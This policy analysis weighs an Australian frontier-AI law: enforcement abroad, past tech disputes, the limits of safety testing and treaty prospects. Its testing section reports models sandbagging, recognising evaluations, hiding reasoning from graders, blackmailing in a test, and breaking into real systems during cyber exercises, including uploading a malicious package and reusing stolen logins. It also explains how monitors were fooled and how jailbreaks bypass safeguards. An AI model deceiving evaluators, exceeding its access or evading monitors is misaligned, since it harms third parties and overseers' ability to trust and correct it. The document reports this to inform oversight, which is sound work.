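None of these methods can recall an open-weight model. A fine punishes the developer but does not delete existing copies. A court could order a hosting site to remove the files, which might slow new downloads, but anyone who already had them could post them elsewhere. A procurement ban applies only to the government, and conditions on a data centre do not apply to people running the model on their own computers.

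The law can affect an open-weight model only before publication, when Australia has little influence over a company that earns nothing there. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release their models' parameters for free worldwide, and they could do so without an Australian office, contract or customer.

Australia has already tried to enforce its law against a foreign AI company that had little reason to obey. In 2021 the privacy commissioner ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet, to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and delete those it had. Three years later the commissioner's office decided that further action was not worth the resources, although it had not confirmed that Clearview had complied.

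### Three earlier disputes

Supporters of a frontier law often point out that Australia has taken on foreign technology companies before. Albanese made the comparison in July, saying that Australia had led other countries in limiting children's use of social media, according to Citizen Digital's *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI*. Australia's record in these disputes is mixed.

The first was over the news media bargaining code, which would have made Google and Facebook pay Australian publishers for news, with an arbitrator to set the price if they could not agree. In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, but then signed deals with publishers. On 18 February Facebook carried out its threat to block news for Australian users, and also took down pages belonging to health departments, emergency services and charities. The block lasted eight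 days. To end it, the government agreed to changes that made it easier for a company to avoid the code by reaching its own deals.

Parliament passed the code, and publishers signed more than 30 agreements. Rod Sims, who designed the code as head of the competition regulator, valued them at more than A$200 million a year. But the government never formally applied the code to either company, and in 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent, said it would not renew its deals. In 2023, Meta blocked news in Canada in response to a similar law and kept the block in place for years.

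Facebook could give up news because, by its own count, news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds. An AI company could make a similar partial withdrawal by holding back its newest model while still selling older ones. It would take a larger risk than Facebook did, because its business customers might switch to a rival that still offered its newest model. The six duties also require much less than the code did. Most of the cost of a safety framework or risk assessment is in preparing it, and a company can then give the same document to any number of governments, whereas payments to publishers were a new cost in every country that copied Australia.

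In April 2024 the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, ordered X to remove 65 posts with video of a stabbing at a Sydney church. X hid them from users in Australia, but anyone with a VPN could still watch. The commissioner wanted them hidden worldwide and won a temporary court order requiring this, but X did not comply. On 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court refused to extend the order. He held that hiding the posts worldwide was more than the "reasonable steps" the law required, and that other countries would probably ignore such an order. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

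That decision is a warning for any Australian regulator that wants to stop the worldwide release of a model. It is less of a problem for transparency duties, because a company can give the Australian government a test result without changing what people in other countries may see or use. A separate dispute with X is a closer parallel. In February 2023 the commissioner asked the company how it dealt with child abuse material, and she later fined it A$610,500 for incomplete answers. X argued that the duty to answer ended when Twitter, the company she had addressed, ceased to exist. It lost in 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, more than two years after the original request. Australian courts will therefore uphold a duty to answer questions, but a frontier company could release several generations of models during a dispute of that length.

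The third case is the best one for supporters. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The companies had lobbied against the law, and Reddit challenged it in the High Court, but they stayed in the country and began closing accounts. By mid-January 2026, the government said platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts. Some children kept their accounts or opened new ones, so the count is a better measure of the companies' effort than of the law's effect on children.

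The age limit shows that large American companies will obey a costly Australian law they dislike, but it was easier to enforce than a frontier AI law would be. Platforms could apply it to Australian accounts alone, and a regulator, journalist or parent could check compliance by looking for a 13-year-old's account. Nobody outside an AI company can see an incident it hasn't reported, so a frontier regulator would need whistleblowers, inspections or access to logs to know whether its law was working.

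### Delayed releases and lost access

Companies have sometimes released AI products late in Europe, and opponents of an Australian law fear the same would happen in Australia. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not release it in Europe until the end of February 2025. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones by about five months.

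These delays are poor evidence about safety testing. Google's delay followed questions from the Irish privacy regulator, and Apple blamed the EU's competition law for its own. Sora also reached Britain late, though Britain had no AI statute. All three products came out before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. A better test will be whether developers delay new models in Europe now that the Commission can enforce those duties.

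The earlier productivity estimates imply that a one-month delay to all of AI's benefits would cost Australia nearly A$1 billion a year. A safety law would probably delay much less than that, because if one developer held back its newest model, Australians would still have its older models and those of its rivals. If the missing model would have supplied 5% of the total benefit, and Australia always got such models a month late, the cost would be about A$50 million a year, the same as the assumed cost of the law. That is large enough for legislators to take seriously, and they could reduce it by accepting documents prepared for European or Californian regulators and by not requiring separate Australian approval before release.

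Companies often threaten to withdraw services and do not always follow through. In November 2026 Google said a new Australian internet safety bill could cut under-18s off from Gmail, iTnews reported. Ministers have reason to be sceptical because Google did not carry out its 2021 threat to remove its search engine, but Facebook did block news, which is a reason not to assume that every threat is a bluff.

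Australia can also lose access to frontier models without passing any law. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted powerful models to selected customers in 2026 for their own reasons. American export rules govern the use of models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 outside the United States, and Corrs warns that a foreign government could restrict or revoke access to a model on which Australian systems depend. The US government could also respond to an Australian law with trade measures. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Legal obligations that closely match California's would be harder to portray as an attack on American business than rules with no American counterpart.

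### Whether Australia needs to train models to have influence

Ministers present investment as a source of influence as well as jobs. In a July statement with Albanese and colleagues, Tim Ayres said Australia should secure AI investment "so Australians shape the future". In a speech that month, Albanese warned that trying to legislate for every risk could leave Australia "missing out on investment altogether", BowerGroupAsia reports. By November, according to White, he was presenting regulation as a way to "influence how the world tackles this challenge".

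If a developer trained a model in Australia, the government would have some powers it cannot have over a company abroad. Inspectors could visit the site, and a court could order staff to preserve logs or stop a training run. If the operator refused, the authorities could cut off the electricity. These powers would matter most for a model that tried to escape before release, when fines and blocking orders are least useful.

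But they would apply only to the models trained there, and a developer could move its riskiest work to another country. A data centre that only runs models would be even less useful to inspectors, since the parameters would arrive from overseas after the developer had made its main safety decisions. Europe's experience also suggests that a government can have leverage over developers without hosting their training. American developers do most of their training elsewhere, so Europe's leverage over them comes mostly from its customers. Australia has far fewer customers, so local data centres would help it more than they help Europe, but they cannot make up for its lack of market power.

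The government has also made its own plan harder to carry out. New energy and water duties may lead companies to delay final decisions on data centres, according to *From Principles to Power Points*, an analysis by the law firm Clayton Utz (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Corrs sees a tension between the ambition to build AI in Australia and the July promise to restrict training on artists' work. Australian copyright law applies to copying in Australia, so a developer can avoid much of that restriction by training overseas and selling the finished model to Australians. Unless Parliament also makes licensed training data a condition of sale, the copyright rule will give developers another reason to train overseas.

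## Whether safety tests can find the dangers

Even if every overseas developer obeyed an Australian testing law, it would protect people only as well as the tests worked. Testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous, but they can't show as directly that it is safe, because a clean result may only mean that the tests missed the danger. The latest models also often detect when someone is testing them.

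### Abilities, behaviour and safeguards

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do. For computer attacks, testers usually set a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". Biology is harder to test, because no responsible tester would make a pathogen to find out whether a model can help. Testers instead use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or design tasks on a computer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on more than 30 frontier systems. The trade association techUK highlights the report's findings that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology goes well beyond PhD level, and that agents with search tools are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Neither finding shows that a novice could make a weapon,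 which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

A model that captures the flag certainly has the ability. If it fails, testers know only that it did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. Someone may connect it to better software a month after release, which might let it succeed. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company thinks.

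Behavioural tests, or alignment evaluations, examine what a model does when it has a choice. Testers invent a situation in which deceiving someone or exceeding its permissions would help the model finish a task. They run the situation many times and count how often the model misbehaves. The blackmail experiment that Andrew Charlton described in July was a test of this kind. Misbehaviour shows that the model will act that way in at least one situation, though critics can argue about how realistic that situation was. If the model behaves well, that is weak evidence of how it would behave in situations the testers did not think of.

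Specialists also attack a model's safeguards directly. AISI's staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government reported that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, but that every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Such attacks can show that a skilled person can defeat the safeguards, but they can't show that the safeguards would hold against other attackers or for longer. The results matter little for an open-weight model, because its users can remove the safeguards altogether.

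### What a thousand clean trials can rule out

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, so they treat the value of *p* that gives a 5% chance of no failures as the highest plausible failure rate. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

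So after 1,000 trials without a failure, the model could still fail as often as 0.3% of the time, or once in every 333 uses. The table applies the formula to a model that people use 5 million times a day.

| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 15 |

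These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But the table shows why a test result that sounds impressive can be nearly useless for rare, severe failures. A company could tolerate 15 rude answers a day, but not 15 attacks on a hospital. Testers would need 15 million clean trials to be confident of less than one failure a day, and about 5.5 billion to be confident of less than one a year.

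The formula also makes the tests look more reassuring than they are, because it assumes independent trials. Real use isn't a series of independent trials, and testers often repeat the same scenarios. If 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios run 50 times each, and the model behaves the same way in every run of a scenario, the testers have closer to 20 trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 15%.

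Users aren't a random sample either. An attacker who fails will try again, and one who succeeds can post the method online, so by the next day thousands of people may be exploiting a weakness that almost nobody would hit by accident. Every copy of a model also has the same faults. If a certain kind of web page can mislead one bank's agent, it can probably mislead every other agent running on that model, so many agents are likely to fail at the same time.

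### Models that recognise a test

A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety if the model could tell that it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) described a Neo Research study in which Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were being evaluated.

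A model that notices it is being tested may behave just as it would have otherwise. A regulator needs to know how the model would have acted if it hadn't noticed, but published results provide little evidence of that. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) examined the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. Investigators who studied the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

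Suppose, as the worst case, that a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 clean trials and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 trials are then evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions is about 7.5%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 works like this, but the 1,000 results would look the same whether it did or not. The second step of the extinction argument describes this situation.

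Testers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to see whether it suspects it is being tested or is planning to misbehave. This is becoming less reliable because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps and can better control what they write when asked. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

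### Tests that caused harm

Testers can make a test more realistic by giving the model real tools and access, but this also makes the test more dangerous. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four occasions on which its models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The usual safeguards against computer attacks were off, as is standard in such tests.

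In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. A third, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it worked out that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from various points.

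Anthropic at first treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after further experiments in which its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

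Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had not tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. By contrast, when Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from its records, it found seven runs this serious across the four incidents, or about one in 69 million. The records cover many models and tasks, so this figure isn't a failure rate for Mythos 5, but it shows how an average can conceal a situation in which a model fails most of the time.

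Government testers had a similar accident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

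The accident also produced evidence about how to interpret a failed test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the exercise and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated. There is still good reason to doubt a clean result if the model knew it was being tested.

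An Australian law that requires outside evaluation should therefore impose containment duties on evaluators as well as developers. Isolating a test network and monitoring it in real time costs money, and the Australian institute has little to spare. If it can't afford to run a dangerous test safely, it would do better to observe the developer's test or share one with AISI.

### What a legal duty adds

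Testing is still useful. Anthropic saw severe misbehaviour in early internal versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. In one training episode, the model reasoned about how to hide its actions from the program grading it, and left this reasoning out of its written notes. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved those early versions, and that Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved". Anthropic added that reckless and deceptive behaviour had not entirely disappeared. Early checks gave the company a chance to improve Mythos Preview, but the problem was still present a few months later in the next model, Mythos 5.

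The UK government says that companies also use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, which may account for some of the 40-fold increase in the time a jailbreak took. The case for a law therefore holds even if the tests are imperfect, as long as companies would otherwise test too little, let too few outsiders check, or publish too little.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only American organisations had access. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, so the gap in testing was short, but it had no power to demand access to Mythos 5.1. An Australian right of access would provide that power, although it would not help if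 American export rules prevented the company from sharing the model.

Outside reviewers also depend on what the company shows them and how long they have to examine it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

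That assurance rests on the models' limited ability, so it will lapse as they improve. The terms of the review were also poor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their own review as "relatively lightweight", and had given Anthropic the right to veto it. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. But examples left out of the public version of the report led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could have known.

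Anthropic has since offered better terms. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that six METR staff now have nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But it kept the right to remove confidential information. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

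That is a legitimate reason, and a law that forced companies to publish everything could make the race between them worse. Parliament could instead give the regulator access to the full evidence and require it to publish its conclusions. Parliament could also set a minimum period for outside testing, because a company in a hurry to release a model has reason to shorten it. However, employees may speak less freely to a body that can fine their company than to invited guests, so the regulator should not assume that a legal right to documents will produce the candour that METR received.

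### Models that never reach the public

A test before public release comes too late for a model the company already uses internally, and never happens for a model it doesn't release. In July 2026 Anthropic's most capable model overall was an unreleased system called Model 2. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was also unreleased. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by AISI staff, warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It offers developers advice on this and does not seek to impose requirements.

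Internal models deserve at least as much attention as public ones because they often run with fewer safeguards and closer to valuable systems. An internal agent may write the code that trains its successor or have access to the computers that store the company's models. IST reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. A day is enough to catch obviously reckless behaviour but, going by the 3/*n* formula, probably not a rare failure.

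METR has tried examining whole companies instead. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored the models. In a later progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a company "much more promising" for risks from misalignment than assessing one model when it goes on sale. This suggests that Australia should require evaluations at regular intervals and before major internal use, as well as before release.

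Checks during training can find a problem while it is still developing. Engineers can save versions of the model at different stages, run the same tests on each, and see when a fault appears. They can also look for tasks that reward cheating and remove them before the model has practised on them thousands of times. Engineers can learn much less from a finished model about how it acquired a fault. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single cause.

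Incident reports provide evidence from situations that testers did not imagine. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring in use and investigation after incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of its four break-ins. It missed the fourth, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January and which Anthropic discovered only in August. Between those dates, METR (2026) reviewed the risks of Opus 4.6 and drew some confidence from several weeks of public use without a major incident. The January break-in happened in internal tests, not in public use, but the reviewers would surely have wanted to know about it. The missed break-in is another reason to require companies to search their logs as well as report what they find.

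Automated monitoring can do much of that searching, but it has limits. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old incidents and found that those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### Whether the extinction argument calls for more than testing

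Safety tests are best at finding abilities and careless behaviour, and worst at finding a capable model that behaves well until it no longer expects to be checked. People who campaign for a testing law because they fear extinction fear that kind of model most. Jones reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human intentions, put the chance that AI could kill everyone in the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If a testing law removed a tenth of a 10% risk, it would easily be worth passing, but a 9% risk would remain, which is more than any government would accept when licensing a power station.

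Anyone who accepts an estimate like Hubinger's therefore has reason to want stronger measures than testing and disclosure. British supporters of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, want to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and have the government restrict its possible precursors. Anthropic cites the difficulty of predicting behaviour from tests as a reason to support a coordinated slowdown. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000, or who worries mainly about cyberattacks, where tests work fairly well, can more reasonably support only testing and disclosure.

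A prohibition would still require tests, however. A government that bans a class of models until they are safe needs a way to decide when to lift the ban, and one that restricts precursors has to recognise them. Tests would also supply much of the evidence that could persuade sceptical governments to go further. A campaigner can consistently want a testing law now and a prohibition later, provided that nobody presents the testing law as adequate protection against extinction.

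The two positions differ most over what happens when test results are inconclusive, as they usually will be for a danger that a model might conceal. The company could still release the model under Australia's six duties as announced, but not under a licensing scheme. Legislators who are convinced by the extinction argument would have to choose licensing for the most capable models and accept that some developers might be unable to get a licence with current testing methods.

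## Whether to legislate before an international treaty

If Australia refused to license a frontier model, the developer could still train it in California or Beijing and release it everywhere else. Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction therefore put little hope in national laws and want an agreement among the countries where developers work. Others could use the same reasoning to argue that Parliament should wait for a treaty. Good Ancestors and PauseAI, an international campaign with Australian volunteers, both want a treaty but have asked for a national law in the meantime.

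### What only a treaty could do

Supporters of a treaty argue that the danger crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI working independently of human control was a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Countries that host developers also have a reason not to act alone, even if they are worried. Suppose the United States and China both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if both race to build more capable AI, 6% if only one does and 2% if neither does, and each would accept up to 5 extra percentage points of risk to get ahead of the other or avoid falling behind. If China races, the United States could cut the risk from 10% to 6% by slowing down, but it would rather accept those 4 points than fall behind. If China slows down, the United States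 would accept an increase from 2% to 6% to get ahead. China faces the same choices, so both race and the risk is 10%. If each could check that the other had slowed down, an agreement would reduce the risk to 2% without either falling behind. An Australian law would barely affect this calculation, because Australia is not in the race.

Separate national rules can also take developers longer to meet than common ones. If 20 countries each required two weeks of their own testing, one after another, a developer would need 40 weeks to test a model. By comparison, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 only about two months apart. Countries can avoid much of this delay by accepting one another's results, as OECD members have done with chemical safety data since 1981, but they first have to agree on test methods.

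These are good arguments against a national law that tries to limit what developers build, but much weaker ones against a duty to report incidents or hand over test results. That duty would apply to a company because it sells in Australia, so the company could not avoid it by moving a laboratory to another country.

### Waiting for a treaty and campaigning for one

The Productivity Commission came close to arguing that a treaty should come first when it gave the lack of an agreed approach overseas as a reason to wait. It was worried about regulating too much, whereas advocates of a pause want a treaty because they think testing laws do too little.

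PauseAI's Australian volunteers propose a treaty to pause the development of general AI smarter than humans until there is a credible plan to make it safe, but they do not want Parliament to wait for the treaty. In September 2025 they petitioned the House of Representatives to require all future frontier systems to pass rigorous independent safety evaluations, and to push for an international pause. The proposed requirement was closer to licensing than to the six duties, because a system that failed its evaluation could not go on sale. The petition collected 168 signatures in 30 days, too few to indicate wide demand.

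The volunteers have had more success with politicians. PauseAI says that its emails and a question at a public meeting prompted five politicians to sign the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. It also reports that a volunteer at a book event asked Andrew Leigh, one of the ministers behind the July consumer priorities, whether researchers' predictions of existential risk meant there should be red lines for AI development, and that he said yes. His answer goes further than anything ministers said when they announced the six duties, though it is not government policy.

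David Gould, a maths teacher and founding director of PauseAI Australia, at first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15%. Recent events have raised his estimate, but he says it is still "nowhere near 50%". He thinks Australia can improve the odds because it has fairly good relations with the United States and is a major trading partner of China. If his first estimate was right, a government that refused to legislate before a pause treaty had an 85% chance of getting neither a treaty nor a law. A milder treaty, such as one on incident reports, is more likely, but Parliament would also lose less by legislating before it.

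One reason for pause campaigners to be wary of a testing law is that ministers who pass it may say they have dealt with the problem. But a government that employs people to test frontier models is more likely to learn that the problem remains.

Some people who reject a pause still want international rules. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that the world may have lost the power to stop AI's advance but can still govern it. On this view, the urgent task is to write rules before geopolitical rivals write worse ones, and a country can begin that work at home.

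### Summits since 2023

Australia, the United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023, along with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and asked developers to test them and be open about the risks. The declaration created no legal obligations and does not require any country to wait for the others before legislating. The signatories accepted that countries would regulate in different ways.

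At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Ministers from more than two dozen countries, including Australia, planned to work on shared thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

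Australia kept the promise it made in Seoul about safety institutes, but did not open its own until June 2026, two years later. It had no institute when it became a founding member of the international network of institutes in November 2024. China, which has the most frontier developers after the United States, is not a member. The members have since removed "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

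In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called on governments to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026. These would be uses or behaviours that no country would allow, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons or copy itself without human approval. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments still disagreed widely at the United Nations this September.

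### The United Nations in September 2026

Albanese called for an international AI treaty when he arrived in the United States that month. Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026) reported that he urged the United States and China to cooperate on the risks. He suggested a pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to ensure that humans "remain in control", according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). Alan Finkel, a former Australian chief scientist quoted by PauseAI, has also said that Australia could help negotiate an AI non-proliferation treaty.

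The nuclear treaty is an awkward comparison. It let five countries keep their weapons, while the rest promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty on the same terms would let the United States and China keep the most capable models and restrict everyone else. Albanese wants those two countries to restrain themselves, which would be closer to the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow.

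Albanese also signed a joint statement with more than 20 other leaders, The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reported. They warned that frontier models posed "serious risks to safety and security" and that efforts to contain these risks were falling behind. The signatories included the leaders of Canada, Finland, Norway and Singapore, and the European Commission. The statement came out about three days after Albanese's office learned of the Medicare breach, which the public did not yet know about.

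President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted governments to be able to audit models themselves, but added that France would take part in the race to build them. Albanese kept pressing for guardrails, and AAP headlined its report *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*. In his speech on 24 September, the day he disclosed the breach, he said that the UN's mission could not be "entrusted solely to the great powers", as Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law*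 (2026) reported.

The Security Council held its session on AI between those two speeches. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted fast, accurate incident reporting, along with common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed building systems that let countries assess frontier models.

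In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 尚 and 谭 (2026) report on a UN Security Council session on AI. France chaired the session, and its foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together through the UN. China called for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that fast progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative argued that each country should decide its own controls over AI, and that any international dialogue should proceed by consensus.

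A treaty that limits what companies may build is therefore unlikely while Trump is president. An agreement on incidents is more likely, because Altman and Bengio both want one and no country would have to give up a model. Kratsios's objection to a pause does not rule out such an agreement. An Australian law could use the agreement's definition of an incident from the start, or provide a first version of that definition if other countries were slow to agree.

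### Limits agreed between companies

With governments divided, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested on 30 November that AI laboratories themselves agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

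OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before seeing each token, the model gives every possible token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually appear probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/n). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure suits an agreement because it is quick to calculate and usually falls predictably as training compute rises, so a developer can estimate whether a planned model will cross a limit.

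Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it as a measure would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks it practises. This can make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

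Perplexity has another problem as a limit on superhuman ability. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models already beat people at this task. It therefore has no natural point at which AI overtakes humans, and the companies would have to choose each limit by judgement.

It is still encouraging that two competitors are arguing in public about how to measure a limit. But either company could abandon an agreement on a limit at any time, and the agreement would not bind companies that stayed out. Agreeing to hold back products might also breach competition law unless governments approved. Outsiders would need to check the measurements, and Australia's institute would be more useful in that role if it had a legal right of access.

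### How long treaties take

The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva show how slow diplomacy can be. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, which may not be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

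If talks on frontier AI began in 2027 and moved at the same speed, governments would start drafting a treaty in 2040 and finish in 2042. Parliament would have sat for five more terms by then, and the three years of high risk that Paul Christiano describes would have ended in 2029.

This is a pessimistic measure, because the Geneva talks proceed by consensus and concern weapons that several participants are building. Negotiators can move much faster. Governments opened talks on the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in December 1986 and signed it nine months later. A frontier AI treaty that moved at that speed could be in force before the end of 2029, though that would still be well after an Australian law passed in 2027.

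### Ozone, where national laws came first

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden made similar rules. Nine years later, countries agreed to limit CFCs under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Australia's Parliament passed the Ozone Protection Act in 1989, the year the treaty came into force.

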